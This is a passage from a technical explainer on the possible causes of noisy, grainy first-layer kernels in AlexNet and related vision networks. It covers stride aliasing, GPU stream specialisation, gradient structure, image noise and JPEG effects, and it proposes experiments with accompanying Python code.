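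Some of the aliasing in these pictures may come from the method used to make them. Reversing the first layer pastes 11-pixel kernels every 4 pixels. Along each axis, three of every four pixels lie under three copies of a kernel and the fourth under only two, which can produce a faint grid by itself. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) describes grid artefacts with a similar origin in networks that generate images.

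The claim about the first layer is a judgement by eye, without a measured spectrum. Chowers and Weiss later measured almost the opposite pattern, a peak at intermediate frequencies, but their networks had smaller kernels and strides, so both observations could be correct.

### Fine stripes sampled every 4 pixels

Suppose a photograph contains stripes at 0.3 cycles per pixel, and a kernel responds to them. Before sampling, its response rises and falls 0.3 times per pixel too. AlexNet records that response only at every fourth pixel, and between two recorded positions the wave completes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 cycles. The whole cycle leaves no trace in the samples, so they show only the remaining 0.2 cycles per 4 pixels, or 0.05 cycles per pixel:

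| Pixel position | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wave at 0.3 cycles per pixel | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Wave at 0.05 cycles per pixel | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

Stripes about 3.3 pixels apart therefore produce the same samples as stripes 20 pixels apart. To find the apparent frequency at a stride of 4, subtract the nearest multiple of 0.25 and ignore the sign. At a stride of 2, subtract the nearest multiple of 0.5 instead:

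| Frequency in the photograph | Apparent frequency at stride 4 | Apparent frequency at stride 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A stride of 2 helps, but it doesn't remove the problem.

In two dimensions the overlap is larger. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) gives a general formula for sampling every $d$ pixels. For $d = 4$, with frequencies in cycles per pixel, it becomes

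$$Y_{\text{sampled}}(u,v) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\sum_{l=0}^{3} Y\left(u-\frac{k}{4},\; v-\frac{l}{4}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is the spectrum of the response before sampling. Each frequency in the sampled response is a sum over 16 frequencies, one genuine and 15 aliases.

The amount of aliasing depends on the kernel, because $Y$ is the photograph's spectrum multiplied by the kernel's frequency response. A smooth blob that removes all frequencies above 0.125 cycles per pixel causes no aliasing. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) points out that convolutional layers could in principle learn such anti-aliasing filters. AlexNet's kernels are probably wide enough for that, but a kernel that only prevented aliasing would look like a blob. The many striped kernels show that training did not strongly favor avoiding aliasing.

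Aliasing happens after the kernel has acted on the photograph, so it cannot put grain into the kernel directly. A grainy kernel can more easily cause aliasing, because it picks up fine detail that then reappears as a false coarse pattern. The stride could make a kernel grainy only if the aliased responses changed the gradients that come back from later layers. *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks* (2021) describes how choices about convolution arithmetic can cause artefacts in a network's responses, and offers tools to analyse their effect on the learned weights.

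Aliasing does not necessarily destroy information either. AlexNet's first layer produces 290,400 responses from about 155,000 pixel values, so the kernels together could preserve everything in the photograph before the network sets negative responses to zero, even though most of them alias. A fine-striped kernel and a coarse-striped one may produce similar patterns of responses, but later layers can still distinguish them because the patterns arrive in different channels. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) also analyzes the layer's filters as a set, and links aliasing to the layer's numerical stability.

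The clearer drawback of the 4-pixel stride is that responses depend on exactly where the stripes fall. Stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel repeat every 4 pixels, so they have the same phase at every kernel position. If a matching kernel gives a strong positive response everywhere, moving the photograph by 2 pixels makes the response strongly negative everywhere, and the network then sets it to zero. Additional kernels with shifted stripes would solve this problem, so it may not explain the missing middle frequencies. Nobody appears to have tested whether the stride causes that gap.

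### Smaller kernels, smaller strides and a cap

Zeiler and Fergus responded by shrinking the first-layer kernels to 7 × 7 pixels and reducing the stride to 2. They compared the new network with their own replication of AlexNet, which is a fairer baseline than the published result:

| | Replication of AlexNet | Modified network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-layer kernels | 11 × 11 | 7 × 7 |
| First-layer stride | 4 | 2 |
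| Second-layer stride | 1 | 2 |
| Later convolutional layers | Partly split between two GPUs | No split |
| Top-5 error on validation images | 18.1% | 16.5% |
| Top-1 error on validation images | 40.5% | 38.4% |

Zeiler and Fergus also found the new first-layer kernels more distinctive, with fewer "dead" ones, and saw no aliasing in the second layer.

The improvement can't be credited to the stride alone, because the kernel size changed too. The other two differences complicate the comparison further. The second layer now receives a grid of 55 × 55 positions instead of 27 × 27, and its larger stride then reduces the grid to about the old size. The network still discards positions, but only after another layer has processed them, which could improve accuracy even if aliasing were harmless.

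The result also doesn't show that the original kernels were noisy. A 7 × 7 kernel has 147 weights instead of 363 and can't hold a full cycle of stripes more than 7 pixels apart (below 0.14 cycles per pixel), so its spectrum will differ from an 11 × 11 kernel's even if both are equally clean. The smaller stride also gives each kernel four times as many patches per photograph to learn from. Neighbouring patches overlap heavily, but the extra ones might still average out some of the batch noise.

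Zeiler and Fergus also capped each kernel's root-mean-square (RMS) weight, the square root of its average squared weight, at 0.1, because they noticed during training that a few first-layer kernels dominated the rest. A kernel with an RMS weight of 0.3 would have all its weights divided by three, while one at 0.02 would stay as it was. They considered this crucial in the first layer, where pixel values run from about −128 to 128 and a kernel with large weights produces very large responses.

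The cap only rescales a kernel, so it doesn't directly change the kernel's noise share. It could still help weak kernels develop by preventing a few strong ones from providing most of the signal that later layers use. It also makes pictures of the kernels easier to compare, because no single kernel dominates the contrast scale. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton mention no such cap in their paper, so kernel strengths may vary more in the original AlexNet.

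### Blurring before sampling

The standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Zhang added a small fixed blur to several image networks at the points where they discard positions. In ResNet50, a 50-layer network, this raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. The network also gave two shifted copies of a photograph the same label 0.8 to 2.1 points more often, depending on the blur. Zhang only partly treated AlexNet's stride-4 layer, because a full treatment would take a lot of computation to produce responses at every pixel.

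More blur isn't always better. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, trained ResNet-101, a deeper relative, and compared fixed blurs with one that adapts to each part of the image:

| Blur before sampling | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 77.7% |
| Fixed, 3 × 3 | 78.4% |
| Fixed, 5 × 5 | 77.7% |
| Adaptive, 3 × 3 | 79.0% |
| Adaptive, 5 × 5 | 78.6% |

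The larger fixed blur cancelled the whole gain, presumably because it removed useful fine detail from the network's responses along with the aliasing.

Stability under shifts is also partly separate from accuracy. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) achieved perfect shift invariance without blur, by choosing more carefully which positions to keep, but found that some blur still helped accuracy. One possible reason is that a network can come to rely on aliasing artefacts and then fail on images with a different resolution or compression format, as *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) argues. *UNet-AF* (2026) still names aliasing as the main reason a convolutional network's output doesn't move exactly with its input.

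### Colour on one GPU, stripes on the other

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton split AlexNet across two GPUs because it didn't fit into the memory of one. Each GPU held 48 of the 96 first-layer kernels, and its second-layer kernels received input only from those 48. The third layer was the first to receive input from both GPUs.

After training, the kernels on one GPU were largely colour-agnostic, and most of those on the other were colour-specific. This division appeared in every run, whatever the initial weights, although which GPU got the colour kernels could vary. Krizhevsky and his co-authors attributed it to the restricted connections between the GPUs. Nothing in the hardware makes a GPU more likely to learn colour kernels, and both GPUs processed the same photographs.

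In the Distill article *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) suggest how restricted connections could have this effect. Suppose one half happens to start with slightly more colour-sensitive kernels. Its second layer can then build colour features more easily than shape features, and as it does, the gradient pushes more of that half's first-layer kernels towards colour. The opposite happens in the other half. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, but they report that the same division appears when they retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other networks, or train on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

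The two groups also seem to exist in networks without a split, which suggests that AlexNet's split sorted kernels that would have formed anyway. Voss and colleagues examined which first-layer kernels connect strongly to which kernels in the next convolutional layer of InceptionV1, a later network. The main pattern in these connections separated colour from black and white, and the second appeared to separate frequencies. They therefore expected that more branches would also sort kernels by frequency. In a small network with four branches, one branch had fine black-and-white patterns, one had medium and mostly black-and-white patterns, one had medium colour patterns and one had coarse colour patterns.

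The claim that the two streams specialise in "every run" may be too strong for variants of the network. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, trained 16 AlexNets with two streams that stay separate through all five convolutional layers. The streams' first-layer kernels differed significantly in colour selectivity in 12 of the 16 networks, and in orientation selectivity and preferred frequency in 10 each. Eight networks showed all three differences. The degree of separation had practically no correlation with accuracy (0.026).

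Several things could explain the weaker result. Tamura varied the batch size and learning rate, and smaller batches tended to give a sharper division. His networks were also less accurate than the original. By the fourth layer, the streams differed in colour selectivity in all 16 networks. AlexNet's halves connect at the third layer, so any division between them has to form early, whereas in Tamura's networks it could form later.

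A follow-up, *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream* (Tamura, 2025), used networks whose first layer had 32 streams of two kernels each. The streams merged in pairs from layer to layer. In all 16 networks, how similar two kernels were in their selectivity for orientation and for colour depended on how soon their outputs merged. In one stream, both kernels preferred nearly vertical stripes, with orientations less than half a degree apart but almost opposite phases. These results support the original explanation, because the streams differed only in their pattern of connections.

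These studies bear on the gap in middle frequencies that Zeiler and Fergus saw. Tamura applied the Fourier transform to his 11 × 11 kernels, and in every network the colour-selective ones tended to prefer lower frequencies. In one network, the average preferred frequency was 0.56 cycles per kernel in the colour stream and 1.91 in the other, or about 0.05 and 0.17 cycles per pixel. A layer with coarse colour blobs and much finer black-and-white stripes could easily seem to lack middle frequencies. But this is at best part of the explanation, because 0.17 cycles per pixel is hardly an extremely high frequency. Tamura's method, which adds up the amplitudes in each ring of the spectrum, should if anything exaggerate the preferred frequency, because outer rings contain more bins.

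Splitting the network across two GPUs does not obviously explain irregular grain in the kernels. Reporting the two sets of 48 kernels separately is still useful, because an average over all 96 would hide any difference in noise between the GPUs. The same amount of high-frequency energy is more likely to be noise in a coarse colour blob than in a black-and-white kernel, where it may come from fine stripes.

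### A gradient made of image patches

The photographs have the most direct route into the kernels. Let $x_p$ be the patch of pixels at position $p$, written as a list of 363 numbers, and let $w_k$ be the weights of kernel $k$. Its response is $z_k(p) = w_k \cdot x_p + b_k$, where $b_k$ is the constant that the network learns for that kernel. A small change in one weight changes the response by that amount times the pixel beneath it, so the gradient of the error $E$ is

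$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_k} = \sum_p \delta_k(p)\, x_p, \qquad \delta_k(p) = \frac{\partial E}{\partial z_k(p)}$$

The sum runs over all 3,025 positions in each of the batch's 128 photographs, or 128 × 3,025 = 387,200 patches. The number $\delta_k(p)$ measures how much the error would grow if the response at $p$ were slightly larger. It is zero wherever the response is negative, because the network discards those responses.

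The gradient for each first-layer kernel is a weighted sum of image patches, and momentum and weight decay only rescale and mix these sums over time. A finished kernel is therefore what remains of its random initial weights plus a weighted sum of patches. In AlexNet's case, those patches come from more than 300 billion processed over the whole of training.

The Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so each frequency component of the gradient is a weighted sum of the patches' components at that frequency. The gradient therefore can't contain a wave that no photograph contains. If the weights $\delta_k(p)$ didn't depend on a patch's content, the gradient would on average have the photographs' spectrum, which is much weaker at high frequencies than at low ones.

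$\delta_k(p)$ changes as the network learns, so the finished kernels don't simply copy that spectrum. Once the kernels have the right amount of a coarse wave, the contributions from different patches cancel at that frequency, while fine waves continue to build up. This is how the linear network of Chowers and Weiss moves towards whitening. The photographs' spectrum controls which patterns can enter the kernels and how fast, and training determines how much of each remains.

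In deeper layers, the equation has the same form, but $x_p$ contains the previous layer's responses instead of pixels. The first layer is therefore the natural place to look for traces of the data. Jorgenson, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Scratching the Surface*, examined this layer in several standard networks trained on various datasets. They found that the sharpness, noisiness and colour distribution of the training images are prominent in the first filters, and they give a simple mathematical justification based on how gradients update that layer.

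Their result makes noisy photographs a plausible cause of noisy kernels. But a grainy kernel isn't enough to infer noisy photographs, because leftover speckle and batch noise can look much the same. The sharpness of the photographs may be easier to infer, since Deza and Konkle's AlexNet learned coarse stripes from blurred ones.

### Training on noisy images

Noise in the photographs can affect kernels in two opposite ways. It is part of each patch, so it directly enters the gradient, which should make kernels grainier. But it also makes fine detail less predictive of the label, so training may make the network less sensitive to that detail.

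The single-kernel model used for weight decay shows the second effect. Suppose each photograph gets fresh random noise of strength $\nu$ in every wave. A kernel that contains an amount $a$ of some wave then passes on noise with an average square of $\nu^2a^2$, which adds to the squared error exactly as a weight-decay penalty would. The fraction of the ideal amount that the kernel learns becomes

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2+\nu^2+\delta}$$

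where $\lambda$ is again the wave's strength in clean photographs and $\delta$ the weight decay. With AlexNet's decay of 0.0005, the model gives these values:

| Training images | Coarse pattern, λ = 1 | Medium pattern, λ = 0.1 | Fine pattern, λ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | over 99.9% | 95% | 17% |
| With noise of strength 0.05 | 99.7% | 77% | 3% |

Noise hardly affects the coarse pattern but removes most of the learned fine one, so the kernel responds to a narrower range of frequencies.

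Aghdam, Heravi and Puig (2017), in *Studying Stability of Different Convolutional Neural Networks Against Additive Noise*, observed such a narrowing in real networks. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of traffic signs, then continued training with copies of the images containing noise with standard deviations of 1, 5, 10 and 20 intensity levels. The average spectrum of the first layer became more concentrated in the two cases they compare in detail, one on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs.

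Noisy training also made the networks much more robust to noise. When the test images contained noise with a standard deviation of 40 levels, one CIFAR-10 network kept 42.4% of its correct answers before noisy training and 83.7% after it. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 78.6% to 76.6%. Aghdam and colleagues note that part of the improvement comes from the final layer, which adapts to noisy input.

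The change in the spectrum is shown only in pictures, and the noisy training was not repeated on AlexNet. A layer's average spectrum could narrow either because each kernel loses some grain or because a few fine-striped kernels become coarser. Only the first would mean that noisy photographs lead to cleaner kernels.

The batch-noise formula suggests that a kernel could learn less fine detail and still end up grainier. The noise in a wave depends on the factor $\lambda^2/(\lambda^2+\delta)$, which was 0.17 for the fine pattern. Noise in the photographs changes $\lambda^2$ to $\lambda^2+\nu^2$, because the gradient depends on everything in the patch, including its noise. With $\nu = 0.05$, the factor rises to 0.84, so the finest waves have about five times as much noise variance at a constant learning rate.

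The effect of noise also depends on whether it varies between presentations of the same image. Aghdam and colleagues made ten noisy versions of each image, so the useful content recurred while the noise varied. The camera noise in an ImageNet photograph is the same in all 90 passes, apart from shifts and reflections. A network with 60 million weights can partly memorise its training set, and it could learn chance correlations between that noise and the labels. These would add fine irregular detail to the kernels instead of suppressing it.

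### JPEG compression

AlexNet's training images also contain compression errors. Krizhevsky and colleagues mention in their slides that they stored the images as 27 gigabytes of JPEG files, or about 22 kilobytes for each of 1.2 million images. An uncompressed colour image of 256 × 256 pixels takes 197 kilobytes, so if they stored the images at that size, compression reduced the data by almost nine tenths.

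JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave, usually more coarsely for finer waves. The rounding removes weak fine detail and adds faint ripples near sharp edges and small jumps where blocks meet. Many encoders also store colour at half the resolution of brightness. These changes carry into the patches $x_p$ and so into the gradient, but no published work appears to have measured their effect on AlexNet's kernels, so what follows is hypothetical.

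The block grid is unlikely to leave a visible line in a kernel. AlexNet trained on random 224 × 224 crops of the 256 × 256 images, with 32 possible offsets in each direction. Since 32 is a multiple of 8, the eight possible alignments between the crop and the grid are equally likely. Within one crop, a kernel with a stride of 4 meets only two alignments along each axis, but over many crops a block boundary is equally likely to fall under any column of the kernel.

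Random shifts don't hide the grid completely, because they change the phase of its waves but not their power. A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels has its energy at multiples of 0.125 cycles per pixel. If the jumps between blocks affected the kernels, they would leave a slight excess of power at those frequencies, only in the horizontal and vertical directions. An 11-pixel kernel would show this excess poorly, since its frequencies are 0.09 cycles per pixel apart. The excess would also be regular, so it couldn't explain grain scattered over all orientations.

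The ripples and rounding errors are more plausible sources of irregular grain, because they vary with the content of each block. But the network would have to learn them despite this variation. Compression also removes weak fine waves, leaving less fine detail for the kernels to learn from, so its net effect could be to increase or reduce the grain.

If the image files stored colour at half resolution, the photographs contained little colour detail above 0.25 cycles per pixel. The colour components of the kernels would then receive weak gradients at those frequencies, and any initial speckle there would fade mainly through weight decay. Under AlexNet's settings, weight decay would still have removed nearly all of it, but in a network with weaker decay or shorter training, fine colour speckle could outlast fine brightness speckle.

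Most ImageNet photographs had probably been JPEG-compressed before the Toronto group rescaled them. Rescaling changed the spacing of the grid of 8-pixel blocks left by that earlier compression. When a photograph's shorter side shrank from 384 to 256 pixels, for instance, the old blocks became 5.3 pixels wide. Because the photographs came in many sizes, the old grids ended up with many different spacings, so their energy is spread over a wide range of frequencies instead of concentrated at a few.

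## How to tell the possible causes of noise apart

The amount of high-frequency noise in AlexNet's kernels can't identify its cause, because different causes can leave the same amount. Suppose the kernels' outer bins, which hold the finest waves, contain white noise with a standard deviation of 0.002. Initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 would leave that much if training shrank their contribution by 80%, and so would initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 if training shrank it by 90%. The noise could also come entirely from random batches. At a learning rate of 0.001 and an average squared error of 0.1, the batch-noise formula also gives 0.002, ignoring weight decay. Any mixture of initial noise and batch noise whose variances add up to 0.000004 would fit equally well.

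The shape of the spectrum helps only a little, since batch noise and speckle left over from the initial weights can both be roughly white. A power spectrum also discards half the data by keeping the power of each wave but not its phase, so kernels that look different can have the same spectrum. Leftover speckle still has the phases of the initial weights, so comparing the kernel's phases with those might reveal where the noise came from.

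Telling the causes apart requires comparing the complete weights with those of the same network earlier in training, or with those of a second network whose training differed in one known way. The table lists how each cause should affect the energy in the outer bins, with the easiest tests first. "Learned detail" includes anything the network learned from defects in the photographs.

| Test | Initial speckle | Batch noise | Learned detail | Effect of the stride |
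| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlate with initial weights | Positive | Near zero | Usually near zero | Near zero |
| Average late checkpoints | Stays | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Change only the batch order, late in training | Same pattern | New pattern | Same pattern | Same pattern |
| Train longer at the same learning rate | Falls | Stays | Rises, then levels off | Unclear |
| Strengthen weight decay | Falls | Falls in the finest waves | Falls in the finest waves | Unclear |
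| Blur the training photographs | Stays | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Change the stride alone | Stays | Little change | Little change | Changes |

These predictions come mostly from the simple linear models, so a real network may not follow them exactly.

### Correlating final and initial weights

If you saved the weights before training, the first test takes seconds. Transform each kernel before and after training, keep the outer bins, and calculate

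$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Re}\sum W_{\text{start}}^{*}\,W_{\text{end}}}{\sqrt{\sum |W_{\text{start}}|^2 \; \sum |W_{\text{end}}|^2}}$$

The sums run over all kernels, colours and outer bins. The star reverses the sign of each phase, so two waves add to the top line if their bands line up and subtract from it if they are opposite. In Python, with both sets of weights stored as kernels × colours × 11 × 11:

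```
import numpy as np

k = np.round(np.fft.fftfreq(11) * 11)
mask = k[:, None]**2 + k[None, :]**2 >= 25      # the 52 outer bins
a = np.fft.fft2(W_start)[..., mask]
b = np.fft.fft2(W_end)[..., mask]
rho = (a.conj() * b).real.sum() / np.sqrt((abs(a)**2).sum() * (abs(b)**2).sum())
```

There is no need to convert the colours first, because the sum over all three comes out the same either way.

The 52 outer bins of one colour component form 26 opposite pairs, and each pair holds two independent numbers, a cosine part and a sine part. That makes 52 numbers per component and 96 × 3 × 52 = 14,976 for the whole layer. If the final weights had nothing to do with the initial ones, the correlation would typically differ from zero by about 1/√14,976, or 0.008. A measured 0.05 would be six times that, which is clear evidence that some initial noise survived. (PyTorch's 64 kernels give 9,984 numbers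 and a chance correlation of 0.010.)

However, a correlation of 0.05 is too small to show that initial noise explains the grain. The share of the outer energy that initial noise accounts for is the square of the correlation, here 0.25%. The correlation would have to be about 0.71 for initial noise to account for half the energy.

The correlation $\rho$ also gives the fraction of the initial speckle that survived, which is $\rho$ times the ratio of the final to the initial standard deviation in the outer bins. If the standard deviation falls from 0.01 to 0.002, a correlation of 0.05 means that 1% of the speckle is left. Weight decay alone would leave a similar amount, 0.9%, after ten passes at AlexNet's first learning rate, so the test is sensitive enough to check the decay calculation.

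One simple precaution is to repeat the calculation after pairing each final kernel with a different kernel's initial weights, which should give a value near zero. Another is to leave out kernels with fine stripes. In the model of Pinson and colleagues, a wave grows from its initial value, so a stripe that training amplified could keep its initial phase and produce a correlation without any leftover speckle.

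Nobody seems to have published this calculation for AlexNet, but initial weights leave detectable traces in much larger networks. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared language models' internal responses, rather than their weights, with those of their untrained versions. After training on about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), each model still matched its starting point, with p-values below 0.01. Even a very faint trace can produce a small p-value or a correlation of 0.05.

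### Averaging late checkpoints

Batch noise keeps changing during training, while leftover speckle and learned detail hardly change towards the end. Averaging the weights of $N$ late checkpoints (saved copies of the network) therefore reduces the variance of independent batch noise to $1/N$ and leaves the rest alone. If $E_1$ is the outer energy of a typical checkpoint and $E_N$ is that of the averaged weights, the energy of the batch noise is

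$$\frac{N}{N-1}\,(E_1 - E_N)$$

For example, if ten checkpoints each have an outer energy of 1.00 and their averaged weights have an outer energy of 0.46, batch noise accounts for 0.60 and stable structure for 0.40.

The checkpoints have to be far enough apart for their noise to be independent, which is hard to achieve at low learning rates. In the single-kernel model with AlexNet's weight decay, for a fine pattern of strength 0.01, checkpoints four passes apart share only about 10% of their noise at a learning rate of 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.001, checkpoints one pass apart share about 95%. Batch noise frozen into the kernel by a learning-rate cut therefore survives averaging and looks like stable structure.

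The spacing of checkpoints also matters if you reuse them from another project. Ricci and colleagues saved 50 snapshots of their AlexNet at logarithmically spaced steps, so most came early, which is ideal for watching the initial speckle fade. But if the first came at step 1 and the run lasted about 90 passes through the data, the last two would be almost a quarter of the run apart, with a higher learning rate at the earlier one, so few snapshots would be usable for averaging.

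### Separating two kinds of seed

A random seed usually determines both the initial weights and the order of the photographs. Changing the seed tells you little about the cause of the noise, because every cause in the table would produce a similar amount of energy with a new seed. Chowers and Weiss found near-perfect agreement between the energy profiles of different seeds, but those profiles don't include phases.

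Changing only the batch order is more informative. If you do this from the first step, small differences can grow until kernel 17 is a vertical grating in one network and a blob in the other. You can avoid most of that by training one network until its kernels have settled, then copying it and training the two copies with different batch orders. The learning rate must be high enough to replace the old batch noise. Any difference between the copies in the outer bins is then new batch noise, and anything they still share there is leftover speckle or learned detail.

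Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) ran part of this experiment by accident in *Going deeper with convolutions*, which introduced the network now called InceptionV1. For their contest entry, they trained seven versions of the network from the same initial weights "because of an oversight". They varied the order and cropping of the photographs between versions. If someone still has all seven sets of weights, it would be worth calculating the correlation between matching first-layer kernels, although the different crops would make the result harder to interpret.

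### Varying training length, weight decay and initial scale

Longer training removes initial speckle but also adds learned detail, so the total energy is a poor guide to how much speckle remains. Running the correlation test at several points during training tracks the speckle separately.

An experiment has to vary training length and weight decay separately. This is easy to get wrong because many common training programs stretch the learning-rate schedule to fit the length of the run, so a longer run also spends more steps at each rate. Changing the learning rate also changes how fast speckle fades, even if the weight-decay setting stays the same.

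Das and Beneventano (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, ran controlled experiments of this kind with ResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the scale of the initial weights and measuring how much the trained network still depended on it. In a nine-layer ResNet trained at a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points across scales, although every version fitted over 99.5% of its training images. Weight decay, the randomness of larger steps, and optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight all removed this dependence. The pattern agrees with the decay calculation, but accuracy depends on every layer, so the experiment doesn't show how much speckle remained in the first one.

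*Get rich quick* (2024) measured the kernels of small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, varying only the scale of the initial weights. It enlarged the kernels to 15 × 15 pixels to make their patterns visible, and set weight decay to zero to avoid confounding. Networks that started with small weights learned much smoother kernels, with about the same training and test accuracy. This is the expected result if the noise is left over from the initial weights, because without weight decay the remnant should be proportional to them.

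Smaller initial weights may also have changed what the kernels learned, as well as how much speckle they kept, since the paper is about how initial scale affects the way a network learns features. The paper's measure of smoothness can't separate these two effects. It scales each kernel to unit energy, convolves it with a small grid that responds to differences between neighbouring weights, and adds up the squares. Ignoring the borders, white noise scores about 5.3 and clean stripes every 2.5 pixels score about 6.9, so fine stripes can score as rougher than pure noise. Correlating the kernels with their initial weights would show which explanation is right.

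### Changing the photographs

Blurring the training photographs is the most decisive of the retraining tests, because only initial speckle can remain at the frequencies the blur removes. The blur can be much milder than the one Deza and Konkle used. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels reduces waves at the inner edge of the outer bins, 0.45 cycles per pixel, to about a ten-thousandth of their strength. Waves at 0.1 cycles per pixel keep 64% of their strength, so the network can still learn its coarser stripes much as before.

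If blurring removes the grain, the next step is to find out what in the photographs it depended on. Compression is hard to test because most of the original photographs were already JPEG files, and the detail JPEG discarded can't be restored. But you can compress the photographs further and see whether the grain increases. Camera-like noise is also easy to add. It should be new on every pass in one run and fixed for each photograph in another, because the network can memorise only fixed noise.

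Two studies from 2026 support the general approach. Jorgenson and colleagues found that noise in the training images appears in the first filters, which is the more directly relevant result. Torralba and Weiss retrained networks with 11 × 11 kernels on several datasets, and each time the layer's sensitivity to each frequency matched what their theory predicted from the images. Those kernels had converged to clean waves, so the experiment is good evidence about learned frequencies but not about irregular grain.

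Changing only the photographs is hard. Chowers and Weiss amplified one component in every patch, but they also adjusted the first layer's stride because overlapping patches would have interfered with one another. The right control for that experiment would be a network trained on the unaltered patches at the same adjusted stride.

The training objective also has to stay the same. AIhub's *high frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (2020) compared an ordinary network with one that had undergone adversarial training, in which the program keeps altering the images to make the network fail. The adversarially trained network had smoother kernels. A difference in noise between two published networks could therefore come from their training objectives, even if both were trained on the same photographs.

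### Changing only the stride

Zeiler and Fergus changed both the kernel size and the stride. A cleaner test would keep the 11 × 11 kernels and reduce only the stride, from 4 to 2, but this would also enlarge the grid of responses from 55 × 55 to 109 × 109, which changes the second layer's input.

Changing AlexNet's pooling step can avoid this problem. The original step keeps the largest response in each 3 × 3 group and moves two positions at a time, which leaves 27 × 27 values per kernel. With a first-layer stride of 2, pooling over 5 × 5 groups and moving four positions at a time covers the same areas of the photograph and also leaves 27 × 27 values. Pooling passes the gradient back only to the largest response in each group, so roughly the same number of patches contribute to each kernel's gradient as before. The pooled values will still differ somewhat, because each is the largest of 25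 responses instead of nine.

If the grain changes, the stride affects it in some way. If it doesn't, the stride is an unlikely cause, although aliasing could still reduce the network's accuracy.

### When only the final weights are public

None of these tests can establish a network's history from its final weights alone. The correlation test requires the initial weights, or the seed and exact software that generated them. The averaging test requires late checkpoints. The remaining tests require new training runs, which can show what a training recipe tends to produce but not what happened in a particular past run. The final weights of the original 96 kernels also seem to be missing.

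You can still continue training from public weights. At AlexNet's initial learning rate, ten more passes through the training data leave only about 1% of anything that the gradient doesn't maintain. Averaging several of these runs, each with a different batch order, would remove much of the new batch noise. If the original fine pattern is still there, the photographs and the later layers are maintaining it. If it's gone, it was left over from either the initial speckle or old batch noise, and this test doesn't show which.

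The size of the weights is another, weaker clue, since a noisy kernel with very small weights may have learned hardly anything. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) describes a network that reconstructs image patches from a few patterns at a time. Of its 450 filters, 296 looked like white noise, and these had extremely small weights. When the researchers added weight normalisation, which fixes the overall size of each filter during training, and changed nothing else, only 76 filters remained in the noise group, and most of those encoded single pixels. This is strong though not conclusive evidence that most of the noisy filters in that network could have learned Gabor-like patterns but failed to because of how training handled their size. AlexNet had a different objective and did not reconstruct images, so this explanation would need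 to be tested separately there.

### InceptionV1's messy kernels

InceptionV1 shows that comparing published networks can suggest a cause of noise but may not confirm it. In 2020, researchers studying its first five layers found that the first-layer kernels were mostly Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, as in every other vision network they had examined, but described them as "messy". They thought it likely that the gradient hadn't reached the early layers very well during training, but said they had no way of knowing. They pointed to a later version from TF-Slim, a TensorFlow library, which was trained with batch normalisation and has cleaner kernels.

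Batch normalisation adjusts each kernel's responses to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the method, shows that if all of a kernel's weights shrink to a tenth, its normalised responses stay the same and its gradient becomes ten times as large. Each training step then changes the kernel's pattern a hundred times as much relative to the kernel's size. A weak, grainy kernel should therefore develop much faster with batch normalisation than without it.

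The comparison supports a modest conclusion. Both versions have 64 first-layer kernels of 7 × 7 pixels at a stride of 2, so that layout doesn't make messy kernels inevitable. If both learned from the same ImageNet photographs, as seems likely, the photographs don't either. It doesn't show that batch normalisation made the difference, because several other things changed. The code that TensorFlow (2016) published for its version differs from the 2014 network in at least three other ways, and the training may have differed too:

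| | InceptionV1 as described in 2014 | TF-Slim version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch normalisation | No | Yes |
| Auxiliary classifiers | Two | None in the network code |
| Largest kernels inside the modules | 5 × 5 | 3 × 3 |
| Local response normalisation | Yes | No |
| Training method | Asynchronous gradient descent with momentum | Unclear |
| Final weights | Averaged over training steps | Unclear |

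The auxiliary classifiers are small classifiers attached to the middle of the network during training. Szegedy and colleagues added them to strengthen the gradient in the earlier layers. If a weak gradient caused the messy kernels, these classifiers didn't solve the problem. The TF-Slim code doesn't use them, so they can't be the reason its kernels are cleaner.

If the published weights came from the procedure in the paper, averaging the final weights makes batch noise a somewhat less likely explanation. Averaging wouldn't remove noise that changes too slowly to average out, though. Szegedy and colleagues also kept changing how they sampled images in the months before the contest, so it may be impossible to reconstruct the training exactly.

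Less is known about how the TF-Slim weights were trained. Guild AI's *TF-Slim models*, a guide to running the library, lists the training script's defaults as a weight decay of 0.00004 and RMSProp, an optimiser that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradient. TensorFlow's team may have used other settings for the weights it released. If it did use RMSProp, that alone could have cleaned up the first layer, since Das and Beneventano found that adaptive optimisers erase the memory of the initial weights.

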